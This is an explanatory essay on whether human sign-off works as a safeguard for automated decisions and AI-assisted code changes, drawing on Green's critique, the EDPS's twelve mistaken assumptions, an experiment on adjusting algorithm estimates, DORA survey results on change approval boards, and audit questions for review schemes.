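Green's second objection is that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame for their failures. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors were responsible for its use, but the disciplined officers had little power over the decision to use it.

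According to Green, an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve it or stop using it. This goes too far if it means a flawed automated check is never worth using, since a reviewer may catch some of what it misses. But the benefit depends on the reviewer's catch rate, and Green's main complaint is that agencies assume such figures without measuring them.

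Under his alternative, *institutional oversight*, an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm must first explain in writing why it suits the decision, and give evidence that people can oversee it and that using it improves the outcome. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary people, then tests with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body must approve the written case before the agency can use the algorithm.

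A software team could follow the same principle by measuring what share of faults its reviewers catch before it counts sign-off as a safeguard. A company has no electorate to approve the evidence, but someone outside the team that wants the automation could do so. The evidence would also need an expiry date, because a new model can change the faults that reviewers have to find.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

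The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, reached similar conclusions in September 2025. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken.

| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
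| How people and technology interact | Automation doesn't influence human judgement. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. The person has the authority to decide. People and machines work better together. The person has the means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's defects. |
| The people | They know what to do. They are able to do it. Their intentions fit the role. |

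Escalation alone works only if the system refers unusual cases to a person. In the worked example, the checker fails to refer three harmful changes a day.

In several of the EDPS's cases, reviewers had the formal power to intervene but could hardly use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Many staff processed them without a proper review.

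The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often oversight fails. It also cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A company that sets targets for merged changes should therefore expect those targets to influence its reviewers, regardless of its review policy.

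### An experiment on adding a human

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's recommendations. The 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, used nine facts about each of several American high-school students to predict how they had ranked in a maths test. Participants made 20 predictions and earned more for accurate ones. Before each block of five, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person.

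The estimates from the two sources were almost identical, and participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group of 108 had to accept each estimate unchanged. The other 184 could adjust it, but they received an estimate from their chosen source only 60% of the time.

| | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
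| Average error of the final prediction | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |

Being able to adjust the estimates made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in their answers, but about 3% less accurate (p = 0.04). They changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping.

The human monitors were also worse at correcting large errors than small ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates furthest from the truth and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

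That conclusion may be too harsh for other settings. Participants had no more information than the model and got no feedback, so a large error often meant that a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, which participants couldn't have learned from the screen. A code reviewer may know something that the automated checks don't cover, such as that refunds use the same setting as checkout. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who have only the information the system has. It also measured the preference for an algorithm over another person's estimate, so it doesn't show whether oversight makes people adopt software they would otherwise reject.

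### What accuracy tests leave out

People also want human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. In the same experiment, participants rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average rating was 75, and over 30% chose 100. They may not have realised that monitoring had made their predictions worse, or they may have thought it was worthwhile anyway.

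One such reason is *contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Levitina argues that the final arbiter of an automated decision can't logically be another automated system. Unlike the monitors in the Swiss experiment, a person who challenges a decision can also provide facts that the system never had. Contestability requires that people know software was involved and that someone can hear their complaint and undo the result, but it doesn't require approval of every change in advance.

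Sign-off can also make someone responsible, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. Green's Detroit example shows the danger of holding someone responsible for a system they had little control over. The person who chose the automation and set the review hours should answer for both, and the reviewer should answer only for what they could reasonably have found in the time available.

Besides finding defects, code review spreads knowledge within a team, so that members can keep track of what is changing and share ownership of the code. This benefit may be shrinking. In Newman and colleagues' Microsoft survey, 50% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. Approvals given without comment probably spread little knowledge. A team that keeps sign-off for this purpose can test whether it works by asking reviewers, a month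 later, to explain changes they approved.

These are good reasons to keep people involved even where they catch few faults, but they don't justify counting an approval as evidence that a change is safe.

### Outside boards and peer review

Many companies require approval from outside the team, such as from a senior manager or a *change approval board*, a committee that decides which changes can go live. The best-known evidence on this practice comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google now runs. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported the main results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which draws on about 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017.

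A survey of software teams compared four arrangements: outside approval for every change to the live service, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Teams that needed outside approval for every change delivered more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their *change failure rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure in the live service, was no lower. Teams with peer review and teams with no approval process both performed better overall, so the survey doesn't show that peer review is better than having no approval process. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no clear link with performance.

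DORA's 2019 report found that respondents whose companies used heavy outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group. It found no evidence that this approval reduced failures.

Later editions mostly address other questions about review. The 2023 report linked faster code review to better delivery performance. The 2024 report linked greater AI use to slightly faster reviews but less stable releases. The 2025 report linked AI use to higher output, but still to less stability. These results don't show whether outside boards handle AI-written changes better or worse than peers.

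DORA's comparisons are correlations in survey answers from people who chose to respond, and the same person usually described both the approval process and the team's performance. A company with an old, fragile system may set up an approval board because changes are risky, and would deliver slowly with or without one. A company may also set up a board after a series of failures.

The lack of a link with failures is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of changes to fragile systems would cause a failure without a board, and 15% with one. If teams with sturdier systems use peer review and also have a 15% failure rate, the survey would show no difference, even though the boards prevented a quarter of the failures on fragile systems.

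The results undermine the claim that outside approval obviously makes software safer. To find out whether a particular board helps, a company could let randomly chosen low-risk changes skip it and compare their failure rate with that of the low-risk changes it reviews. The company could also plant test cases on the board's agenda, as in any other review queue.

### Policies that require or forbid human review

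Current policies range from requiring human review to banning it. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian and OWASP require human review of every pull request. Debian is a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, and OWASP is a non-profit group that publishes security advice. The stated reasons are security and the need for human responsibility. OWASP's guidance is binding only within organisations that adopt it.

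By contrast, StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Newman and colleagues also say that OpenAI has built a process for developing software with little or no human involvement.

StrongDM's ban on human review wouldn't by itself conflict with Article 14, which concerns oversight of a high-risk system in use, not who reads its code. The ban does make the company dependent on its tests and on noticing damage after release, just as a rule requiring human review makes an organisation dependent on its reviewers. Green's demand for evidence should apply to both rules, so an organisation that relies on either tests or reviewers should measure what they miss.

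A third approach is to require approval from senior staff. Press reports in March 2026 described such a rule for AI-assisted changes at Amazon, but it is unclear from them whether it took effect in that form. Requiring senior approval leaves fewer people to do the reviews. Suppose two of the five reviewers in the worked example are senior and must read all 60 escalated changes. Careful reading, at 15 minutes per change, would take 900 minutes a day, and they have 600 between them. Either the queue grows every day or they must cut each review to 10 minutes.

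Any rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also depends on knowing which changes those are. Agents' work isn't always labelled, and authors have a reason not to mention the AI if doing so means a longer wait. Rules based on what a change can affect are easier to enforce.

### Questions for an auditor

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An auditor can use five questions to check whether a review scheme meets these conditions and whether it stops any harm.

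1. How much time does each decision get? Divide the hours reserved for review by the number of decisions. A reviewer who has five hours a day and approves 100 changes has three minutes for each. The average can hide rushed periods, so the auditor should also ask for the times that the review tool records, especially on the busiest days.

2. Can the reviewer refuse? Ask for a recent case in which a reviewer rejected a change that a manager wanted, and find out what happened to the reviewer afterwards. Written authority is weak evidence, as the Polish job centres showed. It is also worth asking whether the reviewer's pay or targets depend on how many changes go out.

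3. How often do reviewers reject changes? People who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. If a tenth of its assessments were wrong, overriding 3.2% could correct at most about a third of the errors. The organisation shouldn't set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless changes.

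4. What share of planted tests do reviewers catch? The auditor should ask who chose the tests, how many there were and whether reviewers gave the right reason for each rejection. If the organisation has never run such tests, it can't claim that sign-off stops a known share of harm.

5. What happens after a refusal? Pick 20 refused changes at random and trace each one. Some will have been fixed or dropped. Others may have come back unchanged to a different reviewer, or gone live after a manager overruled the refusal. If one refusal in ten is bypassed in this way, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. The auditor should then ask who allowed it, whether they gave a reason, and whether the reviewer who refused the change ever found out.
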